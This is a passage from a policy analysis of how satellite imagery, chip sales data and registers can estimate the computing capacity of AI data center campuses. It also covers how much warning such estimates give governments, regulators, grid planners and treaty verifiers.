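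Over a third of this capacity is in other countries, so even a complete satellite survey of China would miss it. Horinger, Zhangbei and the VNET campus together have about 236,000 H100e, or 13% of the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. Epoch AI's chip sales data give a world total but don't show which building a chip went to, because Epoch AI assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group and does not model smuggling into China.

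### The case against satellite images

Horinger supports Heim and Pilz's 2024 objection that images don't reveal the number or type of chips. Cottier and Bye had to use sales estimates and Huawei's documents to identify the chips there, and the choice of chip affects the estimate more than anything else in the calculation. Heim and Pilz also thought power was hard to determine. That objection is weaker now that analysts can count cooling units, but Horinger has no public permit like Omaha's to confirm the result.

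FAS replies that images can still verify construction, and the evidence from Ajman supports this well. Equipment counts can also show when a site doesn't match its permits. In spring 2025, photographs from an airplane showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's first Memphis campus, where FAS says xAI had permission for 15. By October, a satellite image showed 12.

A rough power figure also supports a conclusion about computing capacity even when the chips are unknown. If every rack in Horinger's four AI buildings were full of Nvidia B200s, which Huawei has no evident way to buy legally, the buildings would have about 345,000 H100e at 286 MW. That is less than a third of Epoch AI's early November estimate for Colossus 2. If the cooling estimate is too low by Epoch AI's usual margin, a factor of 1.4, the total rises to about 480,000 H100e, still less than half the Colossus 2 estimate.

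## How much warning governments would get

A government preparing for a large new AI campus needs an estimate of its size early enough to act on, and how early it can get one depends on when somebody notices the site. The calculations below estimate the time available for a model campus that resembles Abilene, built on open land in the United States with identical halls of 147 MW of facility power each. The seventh hall takes the campus past a gigawatt. Seven halls filled with B200s would hold about 890,000 H100e, but the calculations use one million because a campus that starts construction now would probably get newer chips.

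### From cleared land to a released model

SynMax's median forecasts imply that a data hall starts running about 21 months after builders clear the land and 14 months after the first structures appear. Epoch AI assumes five months from a finished roof to a running hall. By Epoch AI's dates, going from the first running halls to a gigawatt took nine months at New Carlisle, about eight at Colossus 2 and at least 13 at Abilene. If nine months is typical, a campus on SynMax's schedule would pass a gigawatt about 30 months after land clearing.

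In November 2025, Epoch AI estimated that data center campuses would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. These were forecasts, since no campus in its database had reached a gigawatt by then. The one-year figure was xAI's plan for Colossus 2, which took about 15 and a half months.

| Milestone | Months left to 1 GW | Range (months) | Error in estimate of final computing capacity | Delay before outsiders can confirm |
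|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land cleared | 30 | 15–43 | Factor of 3 or more | Days to weeks |
| First structures | 23 | 12–40 | Up to a factor of 3 | Days to weeks |
| First hall roofed | 14 | 13–22 | Up to a factor of 3 | Days to weeks |
| First hall running | 9 | 8–13 | About a factor of 2 | Weeks to four months |
| Seventh hall roofed | 5 | 5–9 | Factor of 1.7 | Days to weeks |
| Seventh hall running | 0 | – | Factor of 1.3 to 1.7 | Weeks to four months |

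These ranges are rough. Most run from the sum of the shortest known lags to the sum of the longest, and the last few are based on only three campuses. At Abilene, the first building started running about nine months after its shell was complete, which sets the upper end of the ranges for the roof milestones.

The estimated errors in size are a judgment based on the cases. Before a hall has its cooling and chips, even a careful projection can change a lot. In its June 2026 file, Epoch AI projected that Google's Omaha campus would reach 320,000 H100e in July 2027. On the site page, it now projects about 900,000 in July 2028.

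The last column assumes that someone is already watching the site. Free images then show clearing or a new roof within days, or weeks if it is cloudy. Confirming that a hall is running takes much longer. At Abilene, the first solid evidence that buildings 3 and 4 were running came more than three months after their estimated start. Epoch AI also warns that a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW by the time an update first puts it above 1 GW. Governments would get no warning of a site that is on nobody's list. In SynMax's test, about half of the capacity that opened by June 2026 was missing from the list nine months earlier.

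If the main training run takes 90 days, and further training and safety tests take another three months, a model trained on the whole campus would come out about six months after the campus passes a gigawatt, or three years after the land was cleared. But the company could start a smaller run as soon as the first hall works, without waiting for the seventh, and release that model about 27 months after clearing.

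Governments already have this kind of warning about the next very large sites. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no data center to be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Then it expected three in quick succession:

| Site | First entry in the file | Projected record | Projected capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodnight | May 2025 | October 2027 | 2.0 million H100e |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | January 2025 | November 2027 | 3.5 million H100e |
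| Meta Hyperion | December 2024 | January 2028 | 3.7 million H100e |

The first entries, which record no running capacity, come 28 to 36 months before the projected dates, close to the model's 30 months. Some describe images that analysts bought after the entry dates, so the public had less warning than that. The file also lists no owner or user for Cedar Rapids, so a government could know for more than a year that a site three times the size of Colossus 2 was coming without knowing whose models it would train.

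### When there is no land to clear

Converted buildings give much less notice. xAI put its first Memphis campus, Colossus 1, in a former Electrolux factory. The tracking site gentic.news reports that getting 100,000 H100s online took 122 days from the start of construction, and that a 150 MW substation took 97 days instead of the usual two and a half years. It dates the first chips to July 2024, and Epoch AI says the campus reached 100,000 H100e on September 2.

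Because the walls and roof were already up, an outsider could have seen only the substation, cooling units and generators arriving. Someone who noticed them halfway through the work would have had about two months' warning. Under the assumptions given below, 100,000 H100s can perform about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in a 90-day run, which is above every legal threshold discussed here.

Converting an existing building saves less time at larger scale. Colossus 2 occupies a former warehouse, and Bisnow reports that 200 MW was running six months after xAI bought it. Reaching a gigawatt took more than twice as long, because even an existing building needs a gigawatt of cooling and turbines installed. Meta's tents also shorten construction, but not necessarily the wait for power. SynMax's images show eight weeks between land clearing and the first structures at one tent site in 2025, against about seven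 months for a typical project, but some tents at Prometheus were later finished before their power plants were ready. So a government should expect four to six months' warning of 100 to 200 MW in an existing building, and more than a year's warning of a gigawatt.

### One range for size, and dates that run late

Once the cooling equipment is in place, two errors remain in an estimate of computing capacity: a factor of 1.4 for IT power, which is Epoch AI's margin, and about 1.5 for computing capacity per megawatt when no company has disclosed the chips. If they are unrelated, they combine on a logarithmic scale:

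√((ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²) = 0.53, and e^0.53 = 1.7

When the estimate is one million H100e, the true capacity is therefore between 590,000 and 1.7 million in 80% of cases. Multiplying the two error factors gives a combined factor of 2.1 and a range of 480,000 to 2.1 million, which is right only if both errors always go in the same direction.

Epoch AI uses a narrower margin, a factor of 1.3, for the largest sites because companies disclose more about them and analysts study them more. It uses 1.5 for other sites. A factor of 1.3 is fair for a famous American campus, but 1.7 is safer for a foreign one whose chips nobody has announced.

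Epoch AI gives its forecast dates 80% margins of three months either way at the largest sites and six months at others. The forecasts from November 2025 were less accurate than those margins imply. Only New Carlisle passed a gigawatt within three months of its forecast date, and every error ran in the same direction. Epoch AI says a future site is more likely to be late than early, so the margin should be wider on the late side.

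Opening dates run late because, as at power plants, one late part delays the opening however early the others are. A campus can also be delayed by events that have no opposite that would speed it up. Epoch AI mentions a ban on future data centers in Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the Stargate sites is, and local opposition to another Stargate site in Michigan.

Errors in date and size are also connected. When an opening slips by a year, the owner usually installs a newer generation of chips, which is probably a large part of why the projection for Omaha grew as its date moved back. A late campus can therefore exceed its forecast in H100e even if the analyst predicted its power correctly.

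For a government that only wants time to prepare, unlisted and converted sites are more dangerous than sites that open late. Unlisted and converted sites start operating before anyone expects them, while a delay gives the government more time than planned.

### What a campus could train

Training a model consists of a very large number of arithmetic operations, and laws define the most advanced models partly by that number. Chips in a real training run reach only part of their peak speed, since they spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. Assuming 35% of peak, one million H100e perform

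- 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 = 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations per second
- 10²⁵ operations in 14,400 seconds, or about four hours
- 5.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days.

Given the factor of 1.7 above, the 90-day figure could be from about 3 × 10²⁷ to 9 × 10²⁷ operations. A run in 16-bit arithmetic would perform about half as many, because H100e measures 8-bit speed.

The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, and California and New York use 10²⁶. The table shows how quickly the model campus could pass each threshold, and how much IT power a site full of B200s would need to pass it in 90 days.

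| Threshold | First hall only (127,000 H100e) | Whole campus | Power needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 32 hours | 4 hours | 1.5 MW |
| 10²⁶ operations | 13 days | 40 hours | 15 MW |

The first hall could pass both thresholds within two weeks, about nine months before the campus reaches a gigawatt. A company wouldn't need the hall, since 15 MW fits easily into part of an ordinary data center and is far below the 100 MW at which analysts start to find sites reliably. Watching construction therefore can't show when somebody crosses a legal threshold.

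Capacity forecasts do help show how large the largest training runs could become. Epoch AI estimated in November 2025 that, on current trends, the largest run in two years could use about 2.5 million H100e, or roughly 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in 90 days. On the June projections, only Cedar Rapids and Hyperion could hold such a run at one site, which gives governments two sites to watch and a date before which the run is unlikely to happen.

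A site's capacity is only a rough ceiling on the size of a training run. Epoch AI notes that companies use these sites for experiments and for serving users as well as for training, and that the buildings on a campus may not be networked together. If half the chips are serving users, the largest possible run is half the size. But a run can also span several campuses. Epoch AI calls this uncommon, but developers have done it with models smaller than the leading ones, and if it became normal, a single site's capacity would no longer limit the size of a run. A site's location doesn't show who uses its computers, because customers can rent many of these systems remotely through cloud services, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

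Better algorithms raise capability without any new buildings, so satellites cannot detect their contribution. According to Epoch's figures in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the computing power available to developers grows by a factor of 3.6 each year, and the efficiency with which they use it grows by a factor of 3.0. Together, these increase effective computing by a factor of a little under 11 a year, with algorithms contributing nearly half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If the trend holds, efficiency would grow by a factor of 3^2.5, or about 16, over the 30 months it takes to build the model campus. An official who works out at land clearing what 5 × 10²⁷ operations can produce with today's methods will therefore badly underestimate the AI model that eventually comes out.

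### What the law requires, and when

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (European Commission guidelines of July 2025, reproduced in PPC Land, 2025). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after "it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as of July 27, 2026).

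The second half of that rule matters more. On the model campus, a run that passed the threshold after four hours would reach about 84 times the threshold two weeks later. But companies know well beforehand what they intend to run. Recital 112 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says that training takes considerable planning, including allocating computing power in advance. Steptoe, another law firm, advises developers to estimate the total before a large run starts and to notify the Commission if the estimate is over the threshold. A developer that follows this advice would notify the Commission around the start of training, perhaps six months before release. That is much shorter than the warning from construction, but far more specific, because it concerns a particular model.

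California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), treats a company as a "frontier developer" once it has started training a model for which it "intends to use" that much computing power, but does not require the company to tell the state about the training run. The company must publish a report on the model by the day it makes the model available to others, and it has 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Companies with revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. Even so, California might learn of a model only on the day of its release.

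New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to the law firm Davis Polk, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a model above that threshold, and must report critical incidents within 72 hours. The statement covers contact details and ownership, and developers renew it every two years, so it identifies companies rather than training runs. But the department can require additional information, and could use that power to ask about planned computing capacity.

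These state rules may not last. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft federal bill that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. Officials could use this power sensibly only if they had time to test a model before its release, which makes notice at the start of training more valuable.

California has also ordered a yearly review of its definitions, starting by January 1, 2027. The state's Department of Technology must consider whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered. Satellite data could support a definition based on how much computing capacity a company controls, since outsiders can estimate capacity much better than they can count the operations in a training run. This definition would work less well for rented capacity, because its users are often unknown.

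### Power lines, export licenses and testers

Electricity planners need the most time. Quartz (2026) reports that new transmission lines take five to ten years to plan, permit and switch on, so even the first sign of land clearing comes years too late to plan them. Large power transformers take an average of 128 weeks, or about 29 months, to deliver. A utility that ordered one on the day builders cleared the land would receive it about eight months after the first hall was ready and just before the model campus reached a gigawatt.

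Grid operators get their first warning from developers' requests for a connection, not from satellites, but many of those requests never become buildings. Satellite images of cleared land help operators decide which requests to take seriously, which could be very useful because grid equipment is so scarce.

Export licenses are different because a seller has to apply before the chips leave the country, so the licensing office learns of a sale without needing images. Images are more useful for checking the application and what happens afterwards. A buyer that wants 100,000 B200s needs about 210 MW of IT power to run them. If its site has cooling for only 40 MW, the licensing office can ask where the rest of the chips will go. FAS notes that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department decided to allow sales of advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Epoch AI's file has its first entry for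 the Stargate campus there in June 2025 and lists the first 250,000 H100e for December 2026, so officials had images of the site before the decision and about a year to watch it before the chips were due to run.

Government bodies that test AI models for dangerous abilities have to recruit specialists and build the tests. Suppose this takes 18 months. If the testers start when the first hall's structures appear, they have 29 months before the release of a model trained on the whole campus, and 20 months before the release of one trained on the first hall alone. If they wait until the first hall has a roof, those periods shrink to 20 and 11 months. A testing body that expects developers to use new halls immediately would therefore need to begin hiring when the structures appear. It can't learn from construction which abilities to test for, and if a developer converts an existing building,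 it would have no time to hire anybody.

### Checking an international agreement

FAS recommends that international organizations consider using satellite images to help verify future AI agreements. It points to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), where a team analyzes such images to help check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because the IAEA also sends inspectors into nuclear sites and audits countries' records, and it uses images to help decide where to look. An AI agreement without inspections would have to rely on images for much more.

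How well construction signals would help verify an agreement depends on what it limits. A ban on new campuses above 100 MW would be fairly easy to check, since a typical site shows visible work for more than a year before the first hall opens. A limit on the size of training runs would be nearly impossible to check this way. If countries agreed to stop training large models, one of them could restart on an existing campus, and the one million H100e in the example above would perform 10²⁷ operations in 17 days. The halls would look the same during training as they do when serving users.

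Limits on computing capacity fall in between. Suppose a treaty allows at most 500,000 H100e at a site and analysts estimate that one has 700,000. If the 80% margin of error is a factor of 1.7 and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a one in five chance that the site complies. To be 95% sure of a violation, analysts would need an estimate about twice the limit. Inspectors could settle such cases by counting racks, so images would be most valuable for choosing which sites to inspect.

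Heim and Pilz's doubts about images matter more here than in forecasting, because a government accused of cheating will dispute every assumption about its chips. FAS also says recent sharp images are often prohibitively expensive, at hundreds to several thousand dollars each. That price is a serious obstacle for a volunteer but not for a treaty body, which could photograph 100 sites every month for $1.2 million a year at $1,000 an image.

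A harder problem is that builders would know what the analysts were looking for. When Brazil monitored forest clearing with a system that missed small patches, landowners cut smaller patches. Under a limit of 100 MW per site, a country could build many 90 MW sites or hide its chillers indoors. Developers of the largest models have so far rarely spread one training run over many sites, which makes this kind of evasion difficult, but a treaty would give them a reason to get better at it.

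### What a compulsory register would add

Data centers have no equivalent of the power plant inventory kept by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), and even the national total for their electricity use is an estimate. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* gives 176 terawatt-hours for 2023, about 4.4% of US consumption, citing Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

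EIA has begun to collect some data itself. In March, EIA (2026) announced three pilot studies covering 196 companies in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. The questions cover energy sources, electricity consumption and site features, among other things. Participation is voluntary, and each participant reports on only one data center. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley pressed for a compulsory annual survey. In April, Warren's office (2026) published EIA's reply that it planned to develop a mandatory survey once the pilots ended, by September 30 at the latest. EIA would still have to give public notice and take comments before making responses compulsory.

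Under rules adopted in 2024, the EU already requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of IT power to report their energy use and other figures to a European database every year. But the reports describe the past year, and the public sees only totals for countries and the EU as a whole, so outsiders can't use them to check when a particular building opened.

A survey of energy use would therefore not replace a register of openings like the one for power plants. The register would need each project's planned opening date, updated monthly, and later its actual opening date. Analysts could use old editions to measure how late each type of project usually is and to test forecasts from Epoch AI, SynMax and SemiAnalysis. The register would also list the smaller and converted sites that satellite analysts tend to miss. The power plant data show that it would not make developers' own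 dates accurate.

For estimating size, what owners are asked matters more than how many sites are covered. If owners reported only their IT power, the error in estimates of computing capacity would fall from a factor of 1.7 to 1.5, because most of the error comes from not knowing the chips. If they also reported the type and number of chips, the error would nearly disappear. Companies would probably resist publishing that information, but they could give it to the government in confidence, as California already allows for their risk assessments. A national register would not cover campuses abroad, so governments would still depend on satellite images and chip sales to estimate their capacity.
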